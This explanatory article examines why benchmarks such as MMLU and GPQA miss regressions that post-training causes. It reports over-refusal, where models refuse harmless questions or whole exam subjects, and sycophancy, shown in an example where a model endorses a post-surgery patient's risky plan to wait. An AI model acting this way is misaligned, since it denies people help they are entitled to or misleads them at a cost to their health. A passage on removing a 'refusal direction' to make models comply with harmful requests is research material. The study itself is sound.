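# Why knowledge and reasoning benchmarks miss regressions caused by post-training

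## What the benchmarks test and what post-training changes

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use benchmarks to rank models and to check that a change has not damaged a model. A researcher who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests often runs it through MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, before and after the training. If the score stays about the same, the researcher reports that the method preserved the model's general abilities. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for comparing ways to keep a model safe during further training, describes MMLU as "a strong indicator" of general knowledge and reasoning.

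MMLU and similar benchmarks may mostly measure what a model learned in the earliest stage of its training. A regression is a change that makes a model worse for its users at something it did acceptably before. If the regression is in how the model talks to people, its benchmark score might not change at all. Whether this concern is justified depends on what each stage of training does and what the tests score.

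### Pretraining and post-training

In pretraining, a model learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. Most of what it knows about subjects such as chemistry, contract law or French grammar comes from this stage. The pretrained model can continue a text plausibly, but it does not reliably answer questions. Given an exam question, it may write three more exam questions instead of an answer, because exam papers usually list one question after another.

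Post-training covers all training after pretraining and turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the aim as an assistant whose behavior fits the values in the company's constitution for Claude. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual methods as supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization and reinforcement learning.

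Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers. It mostly changes the form of the model's replies, including their length, their layout and whether the model answers at all. In preference optimization, people or another model compare answers, and training pushes the model toward the preferred ones, which shifts its tone, thoroughness and readiness to agree. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training reinforces those that earn a high reward, so what changes depends on the reward. A reward that stands in for human approval changes the model's manner, while a reward for correct solutions in mathematics or code changes how it works through a problem. Training on correct solutions produces reasoning models, which write a long chain of working before they answer. Safety tuning can use any of these methods to make a model refuse harmful requests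 or otherwise behave more safely, and it changes which requests the model will answer.

### Seven tests

Seven benchmarks recur in research on post-training. For six of them, the score depends on whether the model gives the correct letter, number or formula.

| Test | Size | What earns the mark |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,079 test questions in 57 subjects | One of four letters |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 questions in 14 fields | One of up to ten letters |
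| GPQA | 448 questions, 198 of them in the "Diamond" subset | One of four letters |
| GSM8K | About 1,000 test problems | A number |
| MATH-500 | 500 problems | A number or formula |
| AIME | 30 problems a year | A whole number from 0 to 999 |
| IFEval | 541 prompts | Text that passes a program's checks |

MMLU, which set the pattern for later benchmarks, was introduced by Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. Students gathered its questions from free online sources, including practice papers for the US medical licensing exam. The researchers wanted "to measure knowledge acquired during pretraining", so a model sees at most five sample questions in its prompt. They chose multiple choice because it is simple to mark, whereas text written by a model is notoriously hard to evaluate and has no standard metric. They deliberately left out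 the quality of a model's prose, which was probably sensible in 2020, when the largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9% and guessing would score 25%. They took whichever of the four letters the model gave the highest probability as its answer (log-likelihood scoring), so the model didn't have to write anything. Other evaluators let the model write and then extract its choice (generative scoring).

MMLU-Pro was designed to be harder than MMLU and to depend less on recall. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) describe the original as "mostly knowledge-driven". They removed 5,886 questions that most of a panel of eight small models could answer, added harder science problems, and added plausible wrong answers to the options. Their best evidence that the two exams differ in kind is that reasoning in writing before answering raised GPT-4o's score by 19% on MMLU-Pro, while most models did better on MMLU when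 they answered directly.

GPQA is also multiple-choice but harder, with graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts scored 65%, while skilled non-experts scored only 34% after spending more than half an hour per question with free use of the web. The Diamond subset keeps the questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

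In the three mathematics tests, the model has to produce an answer instead of picking one. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, marked only the final number, but when they trained a model of 6 billion parameters to give the answer without any steps, its score fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. Writing out the steps, the sort of habit post-training sets, accounted for three quarters of the score. MATH-500 is a sample from MATH, a larger and much harder collection of competition problems, and AIME is an American school competition. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) uses prompts typical of both, which require the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box, where a program can find it. AIME problems also serve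 as training data. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) used those from 1983 to 2023 for training and those from 2024 for testing.

IFEval comes closest to testing behavior. It uses 25 kinds of instruction that a program can check, such as a minimum word count, a ban on commas or a reply entirely in lowercase. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) explains that these were chosen because nobody can say precisely when a reply has met an instruction like "write with a funny tone". The paper also reports a more lenient score, which gives credit if the reply passes after the program removes its first or last line, so that an opening like "Sure, here it is:" or a closing like "Hope it helps." doesn't count against the model. This is a fair way to test whether a model followed an instruction, but it discards some of the text where a change of manner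 would appear.

### Which tests developers still report

Headline results for leading models no longer include most of these tests. OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists only one of the seven, GPQA Diamond, on which the six models compared score between 92.6% and 96.0%. The summary table in Anthropic's card includes none of them, although a multilingual version of MMLU appears later in the card. The Gemini 4 results that Google DeepMind published in autumn 2026 also include none.

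The reason is saturation, which Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) define in *EvalSafetyGap* as a benchmark's loss of power to distinguish between the models of interest. MMLU saturated early. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in March 2023, and a year later the leading models still scored between 86% and 87%. *EvalSafetyGap* also lists GSM8K and GPQA among the tests on which models now score close together. GPT-6 Astra scores 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, whose problems are far harder than the school competition problems in MATH-500 and AIME, so it has little room to improve on those two tests. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks.

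Saturation hides improvement much more than it hides damage, so it is a weaker objection than it first appears to using these tests to show that post-training did no harm. A model at 96% on a four-option test has four points left to gain and about seventy to lose before it is guessing. Much of the research on post-training also uses smaller models, which score far below the maximum. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 assistant, for example, scored 41.0% on MMLU-Pro in tests by Wang and colleagues. Research papers, including CapTrack, therefore still use the older tests, and if those tests miss a regression there, the reason has to be what they score.

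### One question, asked two ways

One of the sample questions in Hendrycks and colleagues' paper comes from the professional medicine section. A 33-year-old man has had his thyroid removed because of cancer, and during the operation the surgeon tied off several bleeding vessels on the left side of his neck. Blood tests afterwards show low calcium. The model must choose which of four vessels was damaged. The answer is a branch of the thyrocervical trunk, an artery that helps supply the small glands that regulate calcium. The model is marked correct if it gives the right letter the highest probability.

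Now suppose the patient himself writes to a chatbot from home. He had his thyroid removed on Tuesday, his fingers are tingling, and his calcium has come back at 7.5. He asks whether the surgeon cut something. His sister says low calcium is normal after this operation, so he plans to drink more milk and wait for his checkup in two weeks.

A good reply needs much the same medical knowledge, but a model can have that knowledge and still fail in many ways. It might say it cannot discuss medical matters; refusing a harmless request like this one is called over-refusal. It might lose the one urgent point, that he should call the surgical team today, among eight paragraphs of anatomy, or hedge so heavily that he cannot tell whether to act. Its tone might be cold, or so cheerful that he stops worrying. It might also agree with the sister. She is half right, since calcium often does dip after this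 surgery, and the model could use that to endorse the two-week wait. This is sycophancy, agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy. None of these failures would show up in a choice between four letters, so a model could get worse in all these respects while its score on the exam item stayed the same.

### The argument in three claims

An example like this makes the case against MMLU look stronger than it is. The argument consists of three claims, and they need separate testing:

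1. Scores on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks depend mainly on pretraining.
2. Changes in behavior hardly move those scores.
3. An unchanged score is therefore weak evidence that a training method cost nothing.

Wang and colleagues tested some models both before and after post-training, which allows a rough check on the role of pretraining. Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters scored 52.8% on MMLU-Pro before post-training and 56.2% after it. Llama 2, its predecessor of the same size, scored 37.5% before post-training. The new round of pretraining thus added about fifteen points, and post-training added three or four. Post-training lowered scores in history and psychology by about a point, but raised mathematics by four points and engineering by almost nine. Law rose by five, although it might be expected to behave like history. These results cover one family of models from 2024, and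 other evidence gives post-training a larger role. Hendrycks and colleagues found that an 11-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on other question-answering data scored 48.9% on MMLU, ahead of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 at 43.9%. Thede and colleagues describe current post-training as comparable to early pretraining in the amount of data used, and say it often improves models more than further pretraining would. The claim that scores depend mainly on pretraining therefore seems best supported for recall and least supported for mathematics.

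Changes in a model's behavior sometimes affect its benchmark scores and sometimes don't. Thede and colleagues trained an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model on legal data and saw its MMLU-Pro score rise by 0.4% and its IFEval score by 0.7%, while its performance across languages fell by 16.4%. But refusals can sharply lower a score if the test lets a model refuse. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5*, an outside evaluation of that model, reports so many refusals, especially on biology and cybersecurity, that the evaluators passed the refused questions to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. With those substitute answers, the score on GPQA Diamond was 93.18%. Counting refusals as failures lowered it to 55.56%, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*. Post-training may not explain the whole drop, since Anthropic's safeguards include classifiers that can block a request regardless of what the model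 itself would have done. Still, the case shows that how much behavior affects a score depends partly on how evaluators choose to do the scoring.

How strongly an unchanged score suggests that a method did no harm depends on the kind of harm. The strength of the evidence is the probability of an unchanged score if the method did no harm, divided by the probability of the same result if it did. If a method makes a model refuse one in ten harmless medical questions, but the scoring never gives the model a chance to refuse, the MMLU score will very likely stay the same with or without that harm. The ratio is then about one, so the score provides no evidence about the refusals. If the method had instead erased a tenth of the model's medical knowledge, scores on the medical subjects would probably have fallen, so unchanged scores would be good evidence against that loss.

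### Knowledge, access and behavior

People tend to lump three different things together as "forgetting". A model has lost knowledge when the information is no longer in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and no prompt can retrieve it. It has lost access when the information is still in the weights but the usual question no longer retrieves it, though a rephrased question, a few examples or a little retraining would. Its behavior has changed when it can still give the old answer but by default does something else, such as refusing, hedging or agreeing with the user.

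Even before modern post-training, models sometimes failed to use knowledge they had. Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3 could state the rule for the order of arithmetic operations but then completed (1 + 1) × 2 with the answer 3. Anthropic's card reports scores for two models that can differ in behavior but not in knowledge, because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical computer work, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. Each figure has a standard error of about two points, so some of the gap may be noise, but lost knowledge cannot explain any of it.

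In their evaluation, Thede and colleagues similarly distinguish between what a model can do under ideal prompting, what it does by default, and how reliably it follows instructions. Lost access is hard to classify in this scheme, because whether a model can still produce a fact under ideal prompting depends on how hard someone looks for the ideal prompt. A low score alone is also ambiguous, since the model may have lost the fact or only the tendency to produce it.

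Not every change in behavior is a regression. Safety tuning is supposed to make a model refuse to help with a bomb. Other changes are harder to judge because they are a matter of taste. After supervised fine-tuning on legal data, the Gemma models in the CapTrack experiments gave replies that scored 39.3% lower on verbosity. On the paper's scale, any drop of more than 20% is "catastrophic", but a user who wanted shorter answers would call this one an improvement. Thede and colleagues acknowledge that some changes reflect trade-offs that depend on the application. This makes behavior harder to score than knowledge, since the right length for the reply to the worried patient depends on the patient and can't be checked against a single correct answer, as the vessel in the thyroid question can.

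## How scoring and averaging hide changes in behavior

Scoring and averaging can each hide a change in behavior. Multiple-choice tests avoid the difficulty of judging a whole reply by scoring something much narrower. Log-likelihood scoring only compares the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options, and generative scoring extracts a letter or number from the reply and ignores the rest. The test then averages the scores over hundreds or thousands of questions.

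### Log-likelihood scoring

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. As a formula, the answer that log-likelihood scoring takes from an MMLU question is:

answer = argmax P(o | prompt), for o in {A, B, C, D}

Here P(o | prompt) is the probability that the next token after the prompt is the letter o, and argmax picks the letter with the highest probability. Some evaluators score the full text of each option instead of its letter. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a test of higher-level mathematics, sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an option and adjusts for length, to limit bias toward options of a particular length. The option with the highest score is still the one picked.

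Since only the order of the options matters, the mark can change only if a different option comes out on top. Suppose that safety tuning changes a model's probabilities on a medical question whose correct answer is B. These numbers are invented:

| How the model's reply begins | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| B (correct) | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.01 |
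| Anything else | 0.05 | 0.81 (the start of a refusal) |

In a hypothetical multiple-choice item, tuning cuts the probability of every answer letter to a fifth of what it was. The correct answer, B, is still three times as likely as C, the next most likely letter, so an evaluator that compares letter probabilities marks the item correct before and after tuning. But the model's most likely reply is now a refusal, which the evaluator would mark wrong under generative scoring.

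If tuning multiplies all four probabilities by the same factor, their order cannot change, however small the factor is. The mark depends on the gap in log-probability between the correct option and its nearest rival. In the example, that gap is about 1.1 both before tuning, ln(0.60/0.20), and after it, ln(0.12/0.04). Tuning would have to shrink the gap by more than 1.1 to change the mark. Losing knowledge of which vessel feeds a gland could easily do that, because it makes the correct option less probable relative to the others. A new habit of refusing, apologizing or opening with a compliment mostly lowers the probabilities of all four letters together. Real tuning won't scale the letters exactly equally, so some close items will probably flip, either from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

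Safety researchers do score models this way. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) proposes a defense against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules, and takes its MMLU results from the model's scores for the first token. According to the paper, these scores are meaningful even when the model would have begun with filler such as "The answer is". This method is reasonable for a test of knowledge, and it is fast because each question needs only one pass through the model. But it gives the same mark to a model that would have begun with an apology, so the result cannot show whether the defense made the model refuse MMLU questions.

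### When the first token and the written answer disagree

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024; not the Wang and colleagues who built MMLU-Pro) measured how much the two kinds of scoring disagree. They gave six chat models MMLU questions and told them to reply with a single letter. For each question, they recorded the letter with the highest first-token probability, then let the model write its reply and used a trained classifier to identify the option it chose.

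| Model | Questions on which the two disagree | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

For anyone who relies on totals, the Mistral rows matter more than the Llama 2 rows, even though the Llama 2 rows look worst. For the second Mistral model, the two methods chose different answers on one question in ten, yet the scores differ by only 0.4 points. Most of the disagreements cancelled out or fell on questions the model got wrong with both methods.

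The smallest Llama model also refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, which asks whether a character in a short story did something clearly wrong. First-token scoring did not detect these refusals. Generative scoring revealed them in that subject's results, but the model's overall score was still six points higher with generative scoring than with first-token scoring. Someone who compared only the overall scores would have concluded that the model looked better when allowed to write, and would have missed that it refused an entire subject.

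Refusals were much more common on survey questions about public issues. Llama 2 7B refused up to 51.4% of those, and its first token and written answer disagreed up to 66.2% of the time. The larger Llama models did both less often. All six models date from 2023 or early 2024, and current models may well be better at replying with a single letter when told to. The figures are therefore stronger evidence that the two methods can disagree than of how often they disagree today. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers were also more consistent when researchers altered the prompts, and it cautions strongly against relying on the first token alone.

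More recent safety tuning can also make models refuse ordinary test questions. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) counted refusals on seven standard benchmarks, including MMLU, GPQA Diamond and GSM8K, and on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that contain alarming keywords. Models trained with a safety-tuning method called Deep Alignment often refused at least 10% of harmless requests, while models using the paper's own method refused almost none.

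Log-likelihood scores are still somewhat sensitive to post-training. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) scored 51 models by log-likelihood and by prompting. Accuracy rose with model size at about the same rate under both methods, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.54. This supports using log-likelihood, which takes less compute. But the models ranged from 0.135 billion to 67 billion parameters, so the comparison mostly reflects differences in size. It provides little evidence about whether either score would change if safety tuning made a single model slightly quicker to refuse.

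In their main experiment, Bondielli and colleagues turned each answer option into a full statement and checked which statement the model gave the highest probability, so the model never had to choose between options. Across 95 models and 88,910 questions, instruction tuning (post-training on examples of instructions and good responses) had only a limited effect on accuracy by this measure, although it clearly helped when models were prompted to pick an answer. The researchers take this to mean that instruction tuning mainly improves how a model turns its ranking of the options into an answer, and changes the ranking itself much less. This is fairly weak support for the idea that knowledge comes mostly from pretraining, because most models gave their top two statements nearly the same probability, so small differences in wording could decide between them.

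### Situations the prompts leave out

Even a perfect reading of the model's answers would cover only the situations that a test sets up. A standard MMLU prompt consists of a question, four options and perhaps a few worked examples. It has no system prompt, where a company that deploys a model puts its standing instructions, and no second turn in which the user pushes back. The user also never states a belief. The thyroid patient's message included his sister's opinion, which could lead a model to give a sycophantic answer, but an exam question contains no such opinion.

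*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) allows a rough comparison of exam scores and sycophancy in five models. The models answered 85.4% of 50 multiple-choice MMLU questions correctly, but chose the non-sycophantic option on only 33.7% of 70 multiple-choice items from a sycophancy test. It is unclear how much of that low figure reflects a strict test, but a good exam score evidently doesn't rule out a strong tendency to agree with the user. The paper also cites an earlier study, IatroBench, in which all five models that could be compared gave less information about a clinical case when a patient asked than when a physician did. MMLU would miss this difference because it doesn't vary who is asking.

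Few exam questions come near the boundary between what a model should answer and what it should refuse. MMLU includes subjects such as virology and computer security, but a question about accounting or astronomy gives even an overcautious model little reason to refuse. XSTest and OR-Bench target this boundary directly. In Gringras's main experiment, six leading models from February 2026 refused harmless prompts from these two tests 30.9% of the time.

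Users also rarely supply the four answer options. When Gringras removed them from the 50 MMLU questions, accuracy fell from 85.4% to 76.2%, and all five models did worse, by 7 to 11 points. Much of the drop may be because recognizing an answer is easier than recalling it. Some may come from the grading, because a program checked the letter answers while another language model judged the written answers. A few questions also made little sense without their options, and leaving out three of these cut the gap from 8.8 points to 6.0 in the half of the experiment that used plain, single prompts.

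An evaluator cannot correct for the format by subtracting a fixed amount from every multiple-choice score, because on the sycophancy items the models scored higher without the options (53.3%) than with them (33.7%), and the gain ranged from 3 points for GPT-5.2 to 33 for Claude Opus 4.6. A developer who tunes a model against sycophancy may therefore get quite different results depending on which format they use to test it.

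### Small losses in a large average

Suppose an evaluator uses generative scoring, so refusals count as wrong answers. MMLU's public test file has 14,042 questions. If tuning makes a model refuse 0.5% of them at random, it refuses about 70. A model with 80% accuracy would have answered about 56 of those correctly, so its score falls by 0.4 percentage points. The other 14 refusals don't lower the score, because the model would have got those questions wrong anyway.

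A loss of 0.4 points is within the score's 95% margin of error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from all the questions its designers might have asked. The standard error of a score is then √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For an MMLU score of 80%, the standard error is 0.34 points, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or 0.66 points. If a researcher treats the scores before and after tuning as independent, the margin for the difference between them is about 0.94 points. Comparing the two models question by question reduces the error, but readers can't do this when a paper reports only the two total scores.

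Most other tests have far fewer questions, so they can hide larger drops in performance. The table applies Miller's formula to a model that scores 80% on each test. The last column gives the share of questions the model would have to refuse at random before its score fell by the margin of error for a single score.

| Test | Questions | 95% margin, in points | Refusals needed to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
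| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.7 | 0.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 0.7 | 0.9% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 3.5 | 4.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 5.6 | 7.0% |
| AIME (one year) | 30 | 14.3 | 17.9% |

By this calculation, a model could refuse one in six AIME problems and the drop in its score would still look like noise. Few models have any reason to refuse a math problem, but the same calculation applies to a model that now fails to put its answer in the required box.

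Refusals tend to be concentrated on sensitive topics, which exam questions rarely touch on, so a low refusal rate on a whole test can hide frequent refusals on those topics. If 1% of the questions are sensitive, a model that refuses half of those and nothing else has a refusal rate of 0.5% on the whole test. Users who mostly asked about drugs, security or sex would see refusals far more often. Averaging over subjects has a similar effect. If an evaluator gives MMLU's 57 subjects equal weight, a model that scores 41% in every subject loses only 0.7 points by refusing every question in one of them.

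### Saturation, wrong answer keys and repeated tries

A score on a saturated test can still fall a long way, but under log-likelihood scoring it can take more damage to lower it. A model that answers nearly every question correctly probably gives most correct options a much higher probability than the alternatives. If it gives B a probability of 0.97 and C a probability of 0.01, the gap in log-probability is about 4.6, compared with 1.1 in the earlier example, so tuning can damage the model considerably before C overtakes B.

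Wrong answer keys also limit what a benchmark can detect. Some MMLU questions have a faulty official answer, so researchers built a corrected version, MMLU-Redux. A model that picks the correct option on such a question gets no credit, so if tuning then makes it refuse the question, its score doesn't change. If 5% of the keys were wrong, the test would lose only about a twentieth of its power to detect damage. The problem is greater for high-scoring models, because a perfect model would score about 95% and could score higher only by matching the wrong answers.

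Good test questions are hard to write. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) designed *Humanity's First Exam* around tasks that people find easy, such as counting mugs in a picture or following a simple rule. They wrote the tasks in groups of closely related variants, and 251 groups passed a check that people could solve them. Their audit then removed 115 of these groups for ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers, grading problems or variants that had drifted from the original, leaving 544 prompts in 136 groups of four.

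Kelly and colleagues gave each prompt to 18 models six times and scored the results in two ways. Single-try accuracy, the usual benchmark score, is the chance that one attempt is correct. The stricter score is the chance that a model gets all sixteen attempts right, four on each of the four prompts in a group. The five best models look almost the same on single-try accuracy, at 96% to 98%, but their stricter scores range from 80.5% to 92.4% and average 85.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single-try accuracy and by 29.4 points on the stricter score.

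Much of that widening is arithmetic, as the researchers point out. A model that fails 2% of the time, independently on each attempt, gets sixteen in a row right only 72% of the time. Even so, the stricter score is closer to what matters to someone who uses a model all day. Occasional refusals also lower it sharply. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.62% of the attempts, although Kelly and colleagues considered every task harmless. Those refusals lowered its single-try accuracy by at most 1.6 points, but they lowered its consistency by 4.4 points, from 67.4% to 63.0%.

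Switching to the stricter consistency score would not have made the refusals easier to detect from the total. The 95% margin of error for Opus 5.5 was 2.6 points on a single try and 7.6 points on consistency, so the noise grew about as much as the loss from refusals did. Kelly and colleagues could measure the effect of refusals because they counted them separately. They defined a refusal as a reply that the provider blocked with a safety stop or a content filter, so post-training may not have caused all of them.

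The exam's method is more useful here than its subject. Misreading images caused 73% of the wrong answers, and that kind of error has little to do with tone or compliance. The exam also includes only prompts that at least one earlier model had failed, so its scores are not typical of everyday requests. Like MMLU, it has no system prompt and no second turn.

### How far generative scoring helps

Generative scoring, in which the model writes its answer, solves the problem in the invented example. The evaluator sees the refusal, and the score drops. The score also drops when a model ignores the required format or rambles until it reaches its output limit. Generative scoring is therefore the better method for developers who want to know whether a model still delivers correct answers. Outsiders often have to use it because companies with closed models usually don't reveal the probabilities that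 log-likelihood scoring needs.

A benchmark score combines several kinds of failure into a single number. Claude Fable 5 scored low on GPQA Diamond with refusals counted as failures, and a reader who didn't know about the refusals would think it was weak in science. Similarly, if a score drops two points after safety tuning, the model may have lost some knowledge, started refusing questions, or started writing "the second option" where the marking program expects "B".

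The program or model that extracts the answer adds errors of its own. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) compared extraction methods with the judgment of human readers. Traditional methods often underestimated the models, and language models used as extractors made systematic mistakes. The paper also describes a trade-off between ease of extraction and quality of reasoning. Strict format instructions make the answer easier to extract, but writing freely helps the model reason.

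Errors in answer extraction can be large. In his online account, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras describes a bug in his answer extractor that produced a false 48-point gap on one benchmark, though the scores looked normal. He also describes a joint exercise in which government AI institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore ran GSM8K on the same model and got different results, which they traced to differences in how they extracted answers and how much they let the model write. Singh found that switching only the extraction filter changed a GSM8K score. Post-training is especially likely to cause such errors because it commonly changes how a model formats its answers.

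*Check The Scoreboard* (2026) examines a further weakness in the usual marking scheme, which gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. A model that admits it doesn't know gets the same mark as one that is confidently wrong, while a blind guess on a four-option question earns a quarter of a point on average. If post-training makes a model bluff where it used to admit uncertainty, its score under generative scoring will rise, although most users would probably call the change a regression.

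An evaluator can distinguish some of these failures by recording each type separately. Kelly and colleagues divided failed attempts into wrong answers, refusals, replies cut off at the length limit and technical errors. Across the 18 models, 95% of the failures were wrong answers, but the exceptions were concentrated in a few models. Claude Haiku 5.5 hit the length limit on 2.0% of its attempts, and these were spread over 14.7% of the groups. Identifying refusals also takes care. Gringras found that a simple keyword search for them would have created, reversed or overstated four of his five exploratory findings.

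Scoring the same model by both log-likelihood and generation also helps, where the probabilities are available. If its log-likelihood score holds steady while its generative score falls, the model probably still favors the right answers but no longer gives them. If both fall, it is more likely to have lost knowledge. This is only a rough guide, because the first token and the written answer often disagreed in the Llama and Mistral models.

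## Evidence from inside the models

Some developers publish a model's weights from before and after post-training, so researchers can compare the two versions' internal states and the words each is most likely to produce. These comparisons test the claim that scores on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks depend mainly on pretraining.

### Where a model stores a fact

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base models, which have had only pretraining, with post-trained versions of the same models. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and used causal tracing to locate facts.

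A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers, for every token. Causal tracing replaces these states one at a time to find out which of them decide an answer. Du and colleagues paired true and false statements that differ only in their subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". After four worked examples, the model had to label each statement TRUE or FALSE. The tracing takes three runs:

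1. Run the model on the true statement and save every hidden state.
2. Run it on the false statement and save those states too.
3. Run it on the false statement again, but replace the state at one layer and one token with the state saved from the same position in the true statement.

After the third run, the researchers computed log(P(TRUE) / P(FALSE)). A high value means the replaced state carries information about whether the statement is true. They repeated the third run for every layer and token and averaged the results over many pairs (238 for the statements about cities). The averages showed where the model stores this kind of fact.

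The maps for the base and fully post-trained Llama models were almost the same, with correlations from 0.98 to 0.998 across seven sets of statements, one of which came from data used in fine-tuning. Results for Mistral were similar, with one exception. On negated statements about Spanish vocabulary, the correlation for a fine-tuned version was about −0.08, but that model gave TRUE a probability of about 78% even for false statements, so its outputs for true and false statements differed too little for tracing to reveal much.

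These correlations probably overstate the match. Before comparing the maps, Du and colleagues set every value in the lower half of the range to zero, so the maps agree automatically wherever the swaps had little effect in either model. Even so, the Llama maps differed at some positions by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. An averaged map also shows where facts are stored but not whether each one is still there. If post-training had erased five of the 238 facts about cities, the map would look much the same. Finding such losses requires a question-by-question comparison, like the one in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025).

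Du and colleagues also moved hidden states between the base and post-trained models. States from the base model almost always pushed the post-trained model's answer toward TRUE, but states from the post-trained model often failed to do the same in the base model. The post-trained model can evidently still use the base model's representation of a fact, but has also developed representations the base model cannot use. This supports the view that simple facts come from pretraining, though it also means that post-training does more than change the wording of answers.

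Simple true/false statements leave out much of what MMLU tests. To answer the thyroid question, a model has to connect low calcium to small glands, the glands to their blood supply, and the blood supply to one of four vessels. A model could retain each fact but get worse at combining them, and tracing one-step statements about cities would not detect that. Results from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters also do not establish what happens in today's leading models, which are far more capable and go through much heavier post-training. Ulurmak and Kurban, who reviewed 373 studies, still treat the idea that safety training changes outputs more than representations as a hypothesis about particular models.

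### Truth and refusal

Du and colleagues then looked for a "truthfulness direction" by subtracting the average hidden state for false statements from the average for true ones. The further a hidden state lies along this direction, the more strongly the model represents the statement as true.

The direction still worked after post-training. A classifier built from the base Llama model's direction classified the post-trained model's hidden states for the city statements with 95.9% accuracy, compared with 94.7% for one built from the post-trained model's own direction. Across six datasets, accuracy with the base direction was never more than 2.3 percentage points below accuracy with the post-trained model's own direction. Adding the base direction to the post-trained model's hidden states also changed the model's answers about as effectively as adding its own direction did.

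The results for refusal were different. The researchers found a "refusal direction" by the same subtraction, using harmful and harmless requests. If a direction controls refusal, removing it should make a model comply with harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones. The table gives the results for the fully post-trained Llama model on 100 requests of each kind.

| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after removing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
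|---|---|---|
| No change made | 98% | 0% |
| The model itself | 1% | 100% |
| A version with supervised fine-tuning only | 36% | 98% |
| The base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's refusal direction had almost no effect on the fully post-trained model. Du and colleagues cite earlier work in which a refusal direction transferred from a post-trained model to its base model, the reverse of the pattern for facts. Some refusal behavior exists before post-training, however. The base Llama model already refused 21% of the harmful requests, and its refusal direction made the version with only supervised fine-tuning refuse 85% of harmless ones. The researchers counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "I can't" at the start of a reply. This method is crude, but the differences in the table are too large for it to explain.

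In these models, then, post-training changed refusal, which log-likelihood scoring cannot detect, much more than it changed the handling of simple facts.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The idea that post-training leaves a model's knowledge mostly unchanged goes back to at least 2023, when *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al.) called it the superficial alignment hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment (post-training) teaches it which format to use with people.

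LIMA is a 65-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on only 1,000 carefully chosen questions and answers. People judged its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons, and equal to or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, in 65%. This was a remarkable result from so few examples in 2023, but it is better evidence about format than about knowledge, because people can prefer a pleasant answer even when it is wrong.

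Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, showed how badly a judge's comparisons of model responses can mislead. They trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 math problems. The LIMA copy scored 14.7% on GSM8K and the math copy scored 46.5%, but GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the LIMA copy's responses 84.4% of the time.

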